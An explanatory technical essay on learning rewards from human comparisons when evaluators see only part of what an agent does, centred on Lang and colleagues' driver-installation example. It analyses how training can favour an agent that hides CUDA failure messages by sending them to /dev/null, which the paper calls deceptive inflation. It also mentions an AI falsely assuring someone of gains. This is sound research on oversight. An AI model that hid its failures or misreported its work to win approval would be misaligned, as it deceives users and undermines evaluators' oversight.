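# Formal models of feedback learning from partially observed outcomes

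## Learning a reward from comparisons when the evaluator sees everything

Developers train many AI systems by having a person, the evaluator, compare two things the system has done and pick the better one. Training then makes the system behave more like the winner. The theory of this process gets harder when the evaluator can see only part of what the system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. An AI agent must install Nvidia's graphics drivers on a user's computer, after which it may also try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics chips. The evaluator sees only a log file. A failed CUDA installation normally leaves an error message in the log, but the agent can write its command so that error messages go to /dev/null, where the operating system discards them. The log then shows only that the drivers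 were installed, just as it would if the agent had never tried to install CUDA. The evaluator has to guess which happened, and the agent's training depends on that guess.

The theory of that guess builds on an earlier result for the easier case where the evaluator sees every step. In that case, enough comparisons determine everything about the evaluator's goals that training needs. The proof is a few lines long, and one point in it relies on the evaluator seeing every step.

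### States, returns and policy value

A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of an agent that acts in steps. It has a set of states, each a full description of the situation at one moment, and a set of actions. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function R assigns a number to each state, higher for better outcomes. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

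One run from start to finish is an episode. Its state sequence, s = s₀, s₁, …, s_T, records everything that actually happened, step by step. The return of the sequence is its total reward:

G(s) = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … + γᵀR(s_T)

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less.

In the driver example an episode has a start and then three steps, and γ is 1. The start and the final stopped state carry a reward of 0, installed drivers 1, installed CUDA 10, and a CUDA failure that shows up in the log −5. A hidden failure costs a further penalty r, for an evaluator who dislikes hiding. The sequences that matter most are these:

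| What happened | Rewards at steps 1, 2, 3 | Return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drivers installed, CUDA installed, stop | 1, 10, 0 | 11 |
| Drivers installed, stop | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Drivers installed, CUDA failed with an error in the log | 1, −5, 0 | −4 |
| Drivers installed, CUDA failed with the error hidden | 1, −5 − r, 0 | −4 − r |

(With γ at 0.9, the first row would come to 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.)

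The CUDA installation succeeds only with some probability p, so the agent chooses a policy rather than a sequence. The policy value J is the average return of the episodes that the policy produces. If p is 0.5, installing the drivers and then trying CUDA openly has the value 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, which is better than the value of 1 for stopping after the drivers. If p is only 0.1, trying has the value −2.5 and the agent should stop. The two policies tie at p = 1/3. An optimal policy is one with the highest J, and reinforcement learning methods search for it by trial and error.

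### From comparisons to a reward

Someone had to write down the numbers in that table, and for most tasks nobody knows how to do that. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where any simple formula over the robot's sensors is likely to reward something other than what the designer wanted. But people can often recognise good behaviour without being able to define it, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this.

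Christiano and colleagues run three processes at the same time. In the first, the policy acts and produces episodes, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to earn more of the reward predicted by a second neural network, the reward model. In the second, the system picks pairs of short clips from those episodes and shows them to a person, who marks one as better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. The third trains the reward model to fit all the answers so far. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair. Fifteen minutes to five hours of a person's time was enough to learn most of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games the researchers tested, with feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did.

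To fit a reward to choices, one needs an assumption about how the reward produces them. The standard one is that the evaluator is Boltzmann-rational: they choose the better option with a probability that rises with the difference in value. For two state sequences s and s′,

P(s ≻ s′) = σ(β(G(s) − G(s′))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The positive number β controls how reliably the evaluator picks the better option. With β near 0, every choice is close to a coin flip, and with a large β, the evaluator almost never picks the worse option. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often one beats the other.

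An evaluator with β = 0.2 compares stopping after the drivers (return 1) with a failure that is visible in the log (return −4). The returns differ by 5, so the evaluator prefers stopping with probability σ(0.2 × 5) = σ(1) ≈ 0.73. The same evaluator prefers a successful installation to stopping, a difference of 10, with probability σ(2) ≈ 0.88, and to a visible failure, a difference of 15, with probability σ(3) ≈ 0.95.

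Training the reward model uses the same rule to infer rewards from choices. For each recorded choice, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to that choice. If the model gave the winning sequence a probability of 0.73, the loss is 0.31, and if that probability was 0.27, the loss is 1.31. Minimising the total loss moves the predicted probabilities towards the frequencies of people's actual choices.

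### What the choices pin down

With unlimited data, the learner would know every choice probability exactly. Whether that is enough to recover what the evaluator values is a question of identifiability, meaning whether two different underlying truths could have produced the same data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) covers this question for a range of data sources, including comparisons. When the evaluator sees both sequences in full, the choice probabilities determine the return function up to an additive constant.

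The argument, as Lang and colleagues give it, rests on the fact that the sigmoid never takes the same value twice. One can therefore undo it. If P is the probability that the evaluator prefers s to s′, then

G(s) − G(s′) = (1/β) · ln(P / (1 − P))

Every choice probability thus determines one difference in return. For any reference sequence s*, the return of every other sequence equals G(s*) plus a known difference, so only G(s*) remains unknown. Comparisons cannot determine G(s*), because adding the same constant to every return leaves all the differences, and hence all the choice probabilities, unchanged.

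In the driver example, a learner who sees probabilities of 0.73 and 0.88 and knows that β is 0.2 can calculate reward differences of 5 and 10. If it arbitrarily sets the value of the visible failure to 0, it concludes that stopping is worth 5 and success 15. The true values are −4 for the visible failure, 1 for stopping and 11 for success.

The missing constant does not change the ranking of policies. A policy's value is an average of returns weighted by probabilities that sum to 1, so adding c to every return adds c to the value of every policy. With the shifted numbers and p = 0.5, trying CUDA is worth 7.5 and stopping is worth 5, so the gap is still 2.5. If the learner does not know β, it can recover the returns only up to a constant and a positive scale factor, and the unknown scale does not change the best policy either.

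Skalse and colleagues give two warnings about results of this kind, one of which is that they assume infinite data. An evaluator with β = 1 would prefer a visible failure to a success, a reward difference of 15, about once in 3.3 million comparisons. Christiano's team collected 700 human comparisons for each robotics task, and in a set that small a difference of 15 would look the same as a difference of 30. The learner can do better by using comparisons with sequences of intermediate value, but it still needs to see the evaluator make some mistakes to measure any difference.

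The other warning is that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the evaluator's noise. An evaluator who never erred would reveal only the order of the returns, which is not enough when outcomes depend on chance. For example, returns of 2, 1 and −4 for success, stopping and visible failure have the same order as 11, 1 and −4. At p = 0.5, however, trying CUDA is worth −1 with the first set, so the agent should stop, and 3.5 with the second, so it should try. Under Boltzmann noise, the evaluator makes mistakes more often when the gap between two returns is smaller, so the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of the gap.

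Real people do not follow the formula. In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because human error does not fall to zero even when one option is far better. A learner that knows about the 10% can still invert the amended rule. If it instead applies the plain formula to such an evaluator at β = 0.2, it would infer gaps of about 4.4, 8.4 and 11.4 instead of 5, 10 and 15. No return function fits these inferred gaps exactly, because the first two should add up to the third, but 4.4 and 8.4 make 12.8. The theorem shows what a learner with the right model could know, but it does not guarantee that any actual system will learn it.

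### Ambiguity in the reward and ambiguity in the return

Different rewards can add up to the same returns, so knowing the returns is not enough to determine the reward at each step. Lang and colleagues give a minimal example with two states, where every episode starts in a, moves to b and ends. Adding 1 to the reward of a and subtracting 1/γ from the reward of b changes the return by 1 − γ × (1/γ) = 0, so no comparison of whole episodes could detect the change.

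The general version is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. It assigns every state a number Φ, its potential, with terminal states at 0. For each move from one state to the next, it adds γ times the new state's potential to the reward and subtracts the old state's potential. (Rewards here belong to moves between states, as in the paper by Skalse and colleagues.) Over an episode, the potential added on entering a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, so the discounted return changes only by −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state.

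In the driver example, if the state "drivers installed" has a potential of 4 and every other state has 0, installing the drivers earns 5 instead of 1, and whatever comes next earns 4 less. A successful episode still collects 11 in total (5, then 6, then 0), and stopping after the drivers still collects 1 (5, then −4). An engineer who inspected the learned reward step by step might think it badly wrong, but it would still lead to the same best policy.

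Whole-episode comparisons cannot detect shaping if all starting states have the same potential, because shaping then shifts every return by the same constant. If the potentials differ, comparisons between episodes with different starts reveal the shaping, but the best policy stays the same because the agent does not choose where it starts. Apart from shaping, whole-episode comparisons leave undetermined only the rewards of moves that can never occur, which matters when developers use the learned reward in another environment where those moves are possible. Exact probabilities for comparisons of arbitrary fragments would determine the reward of every possible move, because these comparisons include a single move against an empty fragment.

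Ambiguity in the return, by contrast, can change what the agent should do. Suppose the data were consistent with a return of either −4 or 2 for a visible CUDA failure, with success at 11 and stopping at 1 in either case. At p = 0.1, the value of trying is −2.5 if a failure returns −4, so the agent should stop, and 2.9 if it returns 2, so the agent should try. The two return functions do not differ by a constant, and more optimisation would only make the agent better at pursuing whichever one the learner happened to choose. Lang and colleagues describe this kind of ambiguity as genuine missing information about what the human wants. It cannot arise under full observation, because the evaluator's choices between a failure and a stop fix the difference between their returns.

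### Where the assumption fails

The proof uses the assumption that the evaluator sees everything only in the choice rule. That rule depends on G(s), the return of what actually happened, and an evaluator can act on G(s) only if they know s.

In 2017, Amodei, Christiano and Ray wrote for OpenAI about learning from human preferences and mentioned a case where evaluators misinterpreted the movement of a simulated robot hand. The learning rule treats each comparison as evidence of how the hand moved, but the evaluators' choices are evidence of how they believed it moved. If the same view misleads them every time, further comparisons only make the learner more confident in the error.

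Much of what software agents do never appears on the user's screen. Lang and colleagues point to ChatGPT's plugins, which OpenAI introduced in 2023 to let the model use the internet and outside software. Users could give an answer a thumbs up or down without having seen the online content behind it, and OpenAI's privacy policy allowed the company to train on that feedback. Devin, a software engineering assistant from 2024, works in a complex programming environment and by default runs some steps in the background. These cases show that users of real products don't always see everything the assistant does, but not that any model learned something bad as a result. Lang and colleagues expect users to miss more in future, partly because longer tasks take people more time to check.

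The driver example shows how the gap affects the proof. An evaluator who has only the log cannot distinguish an agent that stopped after installing the drivers from one that then tried CUDA, failed and hid the error. They must therefore judge the two episodes alike, whatever they believe about the log. Compared with each other, each episode wins half the time, and both win equally often against any third episode. With r = 1, the true returns are 1 and −5, but a learner that assumes the evaluator saw everything inverts the sigmoid at one half and computes a difference of zero.

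## Writing down what the evaluator sees and believes

To model an evaluator who has only a log, Lang and colleagues leave the agent's world and the evaluator's goals unchanged. They add a rule for what the evaluator sees in each state and a table of what the evaluator then believes, and they change the choice rule to use that belief. The resulting model simplifies real people and software in ways that are fairly easy to check with the driver example.

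### What the evaluator sees

At each step the evaluator receives an observation o, such as a line in a log or a camera image. The observation kernel P_O(o | s) gives the probability of observing o when the state is s. For a whole episode, the probabilities multiply:

P(o₀, …, o_T | s₀, …, s_T) = P_O(o₀ | s₀) × P_O(o₁ | s₁) × … × P_O(o_T | s_T)

The product treats the noise as independent across steps. A camera that fails at step 3 and stays dead violates this assumption unless the modeller makes the camera's failure part of the state.

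If each state always gives the same observation, the kernel is deterministic, and an observation function O(s) can replace it. A deterministic function can still hide a great deal, because many states can give the same observation, as when a screen is always blank. In a noisy toy case from Lang and colleagues with two outcomes, the evaluator sees the correct label two times in three and the wrong label otherwise, so each observation is some evidence but none rules out either outcome. The distinction between deterministic and noisy observations matters later, because their account of what standard training rewards covers only deterministic ones.

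The agent acts on the full state, whereas in the usual textbook problem, a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent lacks information. This is a simplification, since an agent that sends its error messages to /dev/null cannot read them either. The simplification does not affect the driver example, because the agent has no decisions left to make after it tries to install CUDA.

### The driver example in full

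The example has seven states, with the rewards already given. The evaluator's observation is whatever the log gains at that step.

| State | Meaning | Reward | New line in the log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S | Start | 0 | none |
| D | Drivers installed | 1 | drivers installed |
| C | CUDA installed, normal logging | 10 | CUDA installed |
| Cₕ | CUDA installed, errors suppressed | 10 | CUDA installed |
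| F | CUDA failed, normal logging | −5 | error message |
| Fₕ | CUDA failed, errors suppressed | −5 − r | none |
| X | Stopped | 0 | none |

The agent has four actions: install the drivers, install CUDA with normal logging, install CUDA with errors suppressed, or stop. CUDA needs the drivers, so an attempt without them always fails. With the drivers in place, either kind of attempt succeeds with probability p. Once the agent has tried CUDA or stopped, it moves to X and stays there. Four letters describe an episode, one for the start and one for each step. For example, SDXX means the agent installed the drivers and then stopped.

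The eight possible state sequences produce only five different logs. The honest stop, SDXX, and the hidden failure, SDFₕX, both leave a log that covers only the drivers. The log is empty both when the agent stops at once (SXXX) and when it tries CUDA without the drivers and hides the failure (SFₕXX). SDCX and SDCₕX both leave a log with two successes.

A successful CUDA installation has two states, even though the reward and the log line are the same in both, because observations in this model depend on the state and not directly on the action. Suppressing errors is an action, so the model can represent its effect on the log only by sending the agent to a different state. Any other action that changes the record can be modeled the same way, by adding states. Lang and colleagues leave out agents that tell the evaluator directly how things went, such as an AI that manages someone's assets and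 assures them of gains that don't exist.

### What the evaluator believes

For every series of observations, the evaluator has a belief B(s | o), the probability they assign to each state sequence s as the explanation of o. Together these beliefs form the belief matrix B, with one row per series of observations and one column per state sequence. For the driver example it looks like this, with blanks for zeros:

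| Log | SXXX | SFₕXX | SFXX | SDXX | SDFₕX | SDFX | SDCX | SDCₕX |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | 1 − p_hide | p_hide | | | | | | |
| Error only | | | 1 | | | | | |
| Drivers only | | | | 1 − p_hide | p_hide | | | |
| Drivers, then error | | | | | | 1 | | |
| Drivers, then CUDA | | | | | | | p_W | 1 − p_W |

Each row sums to 1. When the evaluator sees no message about CUDA, p_hide is the probability they assign to the agent having tried it, failed and hidden the error. When they see a successful installation, p_W is the probability they assign to it having used normal logging. p_W doesn't affect the evaluator's choices, because both kinds of success have a return of 11.

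The matrix has this simple form because of two assumptions. First, the evaluator considers only explanations that could have produced the log, so most entries are zero. Second, the evaluator is equally suspicious of an empty log and a log that reports only the drivers. Lang and colleagues make the second assumption to keep the algebra short, and they say that dropping it does not fundamentally change the agent's behaviour.

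The general theory requires neither, only that the probabilities in each row sum to 1. An evaluator who skims the log and wrongly concludes that CUDA must be working still has a valid row in B, even though no possible episode matches that belief.

### Where the beliefs could come from

One way to fill in the matrix is to suppose that the evaluator reasons perfectly from what they know. Lang and colleagues show how this works in their Proposition C.1. The evaluator knows how the environment behaves and how observations arise, but does not know which policy the agent follows, so they start with a prior, a probability for each policy the agent might have. After each new observation they update their belief about the policy and the states together:

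B(ŝ, s′, π | ô, o′) ∝ P_O(o′ | s′) × [Σₐ P(s′ | s, a) π(a | s)] × B(ŝ, π | ô)

Here ŝ is the series of states so far, s is the last of them, ô is the series of observations so far, and s′ and o′ are the next state and observation. The first factor is how likely the new observation is in the new state. The second, in brackets, is how likely the policy π was to bring about that state, summed over the actions it might have taken. The third is the belief before the update. The sign ∝ means that the evaluator calculates this product for every combination of state series and policy, then divides by the total so that the results sum to 1. To get the belief about states alone, the evaluator sums over policies.

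Suppose the evaluator thinks that every agent installs the drivers first. They give probability 0.5 to an agent that then stops, 0.3 to one that then tries CUDA openly, and 0.2 to one that then tries CUDA with errors suppressed. CUDA installs successfully with probability p = 0.5. The log shows the driver installation, and nothing new appears in it at the next step.

| Policy | Next state | Prior | Chance of that state | Chance of silence | Product |
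| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop | X | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Try openly | C or F | 0.3 | 0.5 each | 0 | 0 |
| Try, errors suppressed | Cₕ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Try, errors suppressed | Fₕ | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |

The products sum to 0.6, and dividing each by that total gives a probability of 5/6 that the agent stopped and 1/6 that it hid a failure. The last step of the episode is silent in either case, so it doesn't change these probabilities, and this evaluator's p_hide is 1/6, or about 0.17. For p_hide to reach one half at the same p, the evaluator would need to believe beforehand that an agent that suppresses errors is twice as likely as one that stops.

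The calculation also shows that a perfect reasoner would usually need two values of p_hide, whereas the assumption of equal suspicion allows only one. An attempt without the drivers always fails, so an agent that suppresses errors always leaves an empty log. If the evaluator starts with the same odds of 2 to 5 between such an agent and one that stops at once, their suspicion after seeing an empty log is 2/7.

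B does not depend on the policy that the evaluator is judging. If training produces an agent that always suppresses errors, every log that reports only the drivers hides a failure, yet the evaluator in the example still puts the chance at 1/6. Contractors who judged the same agent for months might notice the pattern, but the evaluator in this model does not learn between comparisons. A modeller who expects people to notice would have to recalculate B as training proceeds.

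Lang and colleagues' main results don't rely on the evaluator being Bayesian. But Filan (2024), in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, an interview with one of the paper's co-authors, pointed out that if the model uses people's actual beliefs, its description of an agent's behaviour depends partly on how bad the evaluator is at forming true beliefs. Emmons imagined a robot that innocently opens a refrigerator door, and a person who somehow concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. He answered that the model doesn't describe what the robot knows or intends. Because training works by trial and error, it will favour opening the door if doing so earns the robot more approval, and not otherwise.

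Using evaluators' actual beliefs seems right for predicting the effects of training, because their approval depends on those beliefs. A model with ideal beliefs would predict choices that nobody makes. Using actual beliefs also means that nobody can derive B from the environment alone, so someone has to find out what evaluators conclude from a silent log.

### How the evaluator chooses

The evaluator still cares about what happened and not about the log for its own sake. They judge a series of observations by the return they expect to lie behind it:

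(B·G)(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) G(s)

This is an ordinary matrix product, in which each row of B averages the column of true returns. The new choice rule is the old one with these averages in place of the returns:

P(o ≻ o′) = σ(β((B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)))

Full observation is the special case in which different state sequences always produce different observations and B puts probability 1 on the correct sequence. The averages then equal the true returns, and the formula reduces to the rule for full observation.

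For the driver example with r = 1, the averages for the evaluator with p_hide = 1/6 and for a much more suspicious one with p_hide = 0.9 are as follows.

| Log | Expected return | p_hide = 1/6 | p_hide = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | −p_hide(5 + r) | −1 | −5.4 |
| Error only | −5 | −5 | −5 |
| Drivers only | 1 − p_hide(5 + r) | 0 | −4.4 |
| Drivers, then error | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Drivers, then CUDA | 11 | 11 | 11 |

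With β = 0.2, the first evaluator prefers "drivers only" to "drivers, then error" with probability σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69, whether the agent stopped honestly or hid a failure. Under full observation, this probability was 73% for an honest stop and would be 45% for a hidden failure, so the agent that hid its failure gains a lot and the agent that honestly stopped loses a little. The suspicious evaluator prefers "drivers only" 48% of the time, which is about right for the hidden failure but far too low for the honest stop. A learner's inferences from these choices depend on whether it knows about B.

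The rule assumes the evaluator is indifferent to risk, so a log that means 1 or −5 with equal probability counts as much as a certain −2. It also matters that the evaluator averages before comparing. Suppose an evaluator with p_hide = 0.5 instead pictures a single story behind the "drivers only" log, picked according to their beliefs, and compares that with an open failure. With β = 0.2, they prefer "drivers only" 59% of the time, while the formula gives 60%. With β = 2, they prefer it 56% of the time, while the formula gives 98%, so a learner that applied the formula to their choices would badly misjudge what they think.

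Lang and colleagues concede that real people don't compute expected returns like this, and that in a complex environment they don't form beliefs about whole state sequences. An episode with twenty steps and ten possible states at each has up to 10²⁰ sequences, too many for a person to hold a belief about each one. Lang and colleagues suggest that practical work should model people as forming expectations about the features of the state that matter to the reward.

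The model already allows part of this repair. Because a return is a sum of rewards, its expected value depends only on how many visits to each state the evaluator expects. (With discounting, earlier visits count for more.) After the "drivers only" log they expect one visit to D, worth 1, and p_hide visits to Fₕ, worth −5 − r each, which add up to the 1 − p_hide(5 + r) in the table. So the evaluator only needs to judge whether the drivers are there and how likely a hidden failure is. In larger environments the number of states is enormous, and the modeller would have to guess which features people attend to. Lang and colleagues leave that for future work.

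The model also assumes a single evaluator with fixed goals. The paper justifies this with cases where a written policy or specification guides the evaluator's choices, which is plausible for trained contractors but much less so for users clicking a thumbs-up.

The remaining assumption is the sigmoid, which real people do not follow. Lang and colleagues cite, among other work, research on the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. But they call the assumption optimistic because their evaluator is noisy in a well-behaved way and weighs every possibility, so they expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad as the ones in their model.

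They back this up with an example in which no choice rule guarantees a good result. An agent can aim for outcome a, b or c, worth 0, 1 and 2. Aiming for c produces a one time in ten, so it is worth 1.8 on average and is still the best option. The evaluator can't tell b from c, so any choice rule must treat them alike, and a learner that assumes full observation gives them the same reward. If that reward is higher than the one for a, the agent aims for b, because aiming for c sometimes produces a. If it is lower, the agent aims for a. If all three rewards are equal, the agent picks c only by luck.

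The problem here comes from what the evaluator can see, so a different formula for their choices would not remove it. The example doesn't prove that real evaluators always do at least as badly as Boltzmann-rational ones, which is only an expectation about people. A person who marks down every short log out of habit might accidentally correct for an agent that hides its failures.

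## Working out what training will reward

A learning algorithm infers a return function from the evaluator's choices between logs. Standard learning uses the choice rule for full observation, which assumes that the evaluator saw everything that happened, and finds the return function that best explains the choices under that assumption. When observations are deterministic, a short algebraic derivation gives this return function, and therefore the policy that training will favour.

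### Apparent returns and apparent values

Lang and colleagues define the observation return of an episode as the return the evaluator expects after seeing its observations:

G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s))

Here O(s) is the series of observations that the state sequence s produces. G_obs assigns a value to each state sequence, but that value depends only on what the evaluator saw. In the driver example with p_hide = 0.5 and r = 1, the true return is 1 for an honest stop after the drivers and −5 for a hidden failure. Both have an observation return of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

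The apparent policy value J_obs is the average of G_obs over the episodes a policy produces, just as J is the average of G. If observations are noisy, one episode can produce any of several logs, and G_obs is then the average of (B·G)(o) over those logs, weighted by their probabilities.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, derive the same kind of quantity without assuming that the evaluator has beliefs about whole state sequences. Their evaluator judges how strongly certain features are present, and the observation return is the sum of each feature's value times its believed strength. This model also covers an evaluator who sees everything but cannot judge it, such as someone who reads a complete mathematical proof and cannot tell whether it is correct.

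### Why standard learning maximises the apparent value

Suppose observations are deterministic and the learner has unlimited comparisons. Every episode then has exactly one log, so the evaluator prefers episode s to episode s′ with probability

P(s ≻ s′) = σ(β(G_obs(s) − G_obs(s′)))

The learner tries to explain the same probability with some return function G̃ of its own:

P(s ≻ s′) = σ(β(G̃(s) − G̃(s′)))

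As in the proof for full observation, inverting the sigmoid shows that the two differences are equal, so G̃(s) = G_obs(s) + c for some constant c. A policy's expected learned return is therefore J_obs + c, so a reinforcement learning algorithm that fully optimises it will find a policy with the highest J_obs. This is Proposition 4.1 in Lang et al.

The learner's model of the evaluator is wrong but fits the choices perfectly, so a developer who tests how well the reward model predicts new comparisons will not detect the error.

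The proof lets the learner pick any return function, including one that is not a sum of rewards for individual states. In the driver example this freedom does not matter, because rewards for individual states reproduce G_obs exactly, apart from a constant of 3. These rewards are 1 for drivers, 13 for CUDA, −2 for a visible failure, and 0 for the start, the stopped state and the hidden failure. The true reward for a hidden failure is −6, but the learner gives it the same reward as stopping.

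The fit is exact only because the evaluator is equally suspicious of both kinds of silent log. The Bayesian evaluator described earlier had a suspicion of 2/7 for an empty log and 1/6 for one that reports only the drivers. Comparing these two logs gives a value of about 1.7 for installing the drivers, while comparing the two logs with error messages gives a value of 1. No set of state rewards satisfies both, so a state-by-state learner could only approximate G_obs. Reward models for language models avoid this problem because they usually give one score to a whole response.

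### What noise does to the proof

When observations are noisy, the learner's data show which episodes the evaluator compared but not which logs those episodes produced. The observed preference frequency is an average of sigmoids, one for each possible pair of logs. Applying the inverse sigmoid to this average does not give the average difference, and Lang and colleagues note that their argument fails at this step.

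Suppose a fault drops the "CUDA installed" line from the log half the time, without the evaluator knowing. A successful episode then produces a log worth either 11 or −2, so its G_obs is 4.5. An honest stop is always worth −2, and a visible failure −4. With β = 0.2, the learner sees success beat stopping 71.5% of the time and infers a gap of 4.6, when the gap in G_obs is 6.5. It sees success beat a visible failure 77.6% of the time and infers a gap of 6.2, when the gap in G_obs is 8.5. The inferred gaps are also inconsistent. Stopping beats a visible failure by 2, so the gap between success and a visible failure should be 4.6 + 2 = 6.6, not 6.2.

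These errors can reverse the ranking of two policies. At p = 0.27, J_obs is slightly higher for an open attempt at CUDA than for stopping after the drivers (−1.7 against −2), but a learner using either set of inferred gaps would rank the attempt lower. The errors would be smaller with a less reliable evaluator, because the sigmoid is nearly a straight line for small differences. With β = 0.02, the learner would infer 6.47 for the first gap instead of 6.5. So J_obs may still be a good guide when observations are noisy, but the proposition no longer guarantees it.

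### The six policies of the driver example

The agent in the driver example has six sensible deterministic policies. Their values at p = 0.5, p_hide = 0.5 and r = 1 are as follows.

| Policy | True value J | Apparent value J_obs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop at once | 0 | −3 |
| Try CUDA without drivers, errors suppressed | −6 | −3 |
| Try CUDA without drivers, openly | −5 | −5 |
| Install drivers, stop | 1 | −2 |
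| Install drivers, try CUDA with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 |
| Install drivers, try CUDA openly | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The best policy is to install the drivers and then try to install CUDA with errors visible. Training instead selects the policy that suppresses errors. Under both policies, the installation succeeds half the time, which is worth 11 to the evaluator. When it fails, the visible error message is worth −4 and the log with errors suppressed is worth −2, so the apparent value of suppressing errors is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the policy gains apparent value by making the evaluator overestimate it.

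In general, the apparent values of the two policies are

- open attempt: 11 − 15(1 − p)
- suppressed attempt: 11 − (1 − p)(10 + p_hide(5 + r))

and the second minus the first is (1 − p)(5 − p_hide(5 + r)). As long as failure is possible, suppression looks better whenever

p_hide < 5 / (5 + r)

At r = 1 the switching point is 5/6, so an evaluator has to be more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure before training favours openness. The switching point falls to 1/2 at r = 5 and to 1/5 at r = 20. The chance of success p does not affect it, because a successful installation leaves the same log either way and the logs differ only after a failure, when the evaluator sees either an error message or silence.

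At r = 0 the switching point is 1, so suppression always looks better, but the two policies have the same true value because the evaluator does not mind hidden failures. Suppression lowers the true value by (1 − p)r, which is only 0.5 in the table but can be much larger. With r = 10 and p_hide = 0.2, suppression still has an apparent value of 4.5, but its true value is −1.5.

When p is below 1/3, the best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, and standard learning never finds it. The apparent value of a suppressed attempt exceeds that of stopping by p(10 + p_hide(5 + r)), which is positive for every level of suspicion. A failed attempt leaves the same log as a stop, and a successful one leaves a much better log, so the agent appears to lose nothing by trying. If p_hide is above the switching point, training picks the open attempt. At p = 0.1 and p_hide = 0.9, that policy has a value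 of −2.5, true and apparent, while stopping is truly worth 1 but looks like −4.4. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, since the agent accepts a real loss in order to avoid looking suspicious. (The printed appendix has several slips in these comparisons. For example, it sets the suppressed attempt against itself in one place and against stopping in another, where the argument needs the open attempt, and it also prints one inequality the wrong way round. The formulas above follow from its own values for each policy.)

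Lang and colleagues also checked the prediction by simulation. They gave the learner one adjustable reward per state and fitted these rewards to a simulated evaluator's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of the eight state sequences. They then computed the best policy for the fitted rewards. At the settings in the table, all ten training runs ended with suppression. When they varied r and p_hide with p fixed at 0.5, the learned policy switched where the formula predicts. Because the simulated evaluator was built to follow the model, the runs confirm the algebra but provide no evidence about how real people choose.

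### Training without a reward model

Some methods for training language models skip the separate reward model, so it may seem that they also escape the problem. The usual alternative trains a policy π to earn high reward r while staying close to the model it started from, π₀. It subtracts a penalty of λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin from the known solution to that problem. For a prompt x and a response y,

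π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) scales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ ln(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + λ ln Z(x)

Every policy therefore implies a reward. When an evaluator compares two responses to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels out of the difference between their rewards, and the sigmoid rule can predict the choice from the policy's probabilities. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the policy in one training stage instead of two, until these predictions match the recorded choices.

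The reward is now implicit in the policy, but it is still inferred from the evaluator's choices. If those choices follow G_obs, the implicit reward that explains them best is G_obs plus a constant for each prompt. Lang and colleagues make the argument through a more general method from Hejna and Sadigh's *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023), which trains a Q-function, the expected future return of each action in each state. For a fixed policy, every reward function corresponds to exactly one Q-function, so one can fit the Q-function directly to the evaluator's choices. Hejna and Sadigh prove that, under certain conditions, their method converges to the best policy for the reward that fits the choices best, and show that DPO is the special case in which the agent makes a single decision.

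The result for these methods is less exact than Proposition 4.1. Hejna and Sadigh add a term that keeps the implied rewards small, which shifts the fitted reward somewhat. DPO also keeps the penalty for moving away from π₀, so the final policy only leans towards high G_obs. Suppose two responses differ by 1 in G_obs and the starting model picks the better-looking one 10% of the time when choosing between them. After ideal training, it picks that response 23% of the time with λ = 1 and 94% of the time with λ = 0.2. Ordinary training with a reward model usually includes the same penalty. A strong penalty slows real improvement as much as it slows the drift towards what looks good.

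### An evaluator who knows the policy

An evaluator who knows that the agent always suppresses errors will read a silent log as a failure. Lang and colleagues show that J_obs(π) = J(π), even with noisy observations, if the evaluator knows the policy exactly, knows how the environment works and updates their beliefs perfectly.

The proof uses a general fact about probability. A perfect reasoner's belief after seeing a log may be wrong about a particular episode, but averaging these beliefs over all the logs the policy produces gives the true distribution of episodes. The average of the expected returns is therefore the true average return. The evaluator could work out the policy's value without a log, from what they already know.

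In the driver example, an evaluator who knows that the agent always installs the drivers and then suppresses errors has p_hide = 1. With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the policy's apparent value is then 11 − 0.5 × (10 + 6) = 3, which equals its true value. If the agent instead stops after installing the drivers half the time and otherwise continues with errors suppressed, one in three silent logs comes from a hidden failure. The evaluator values each silent log at −1, which is too low for an honest stop and too high for a hidden failure. The apparent value is 0.25 × 11 + 0.75 × (−1) = 2, which also equals the true value.

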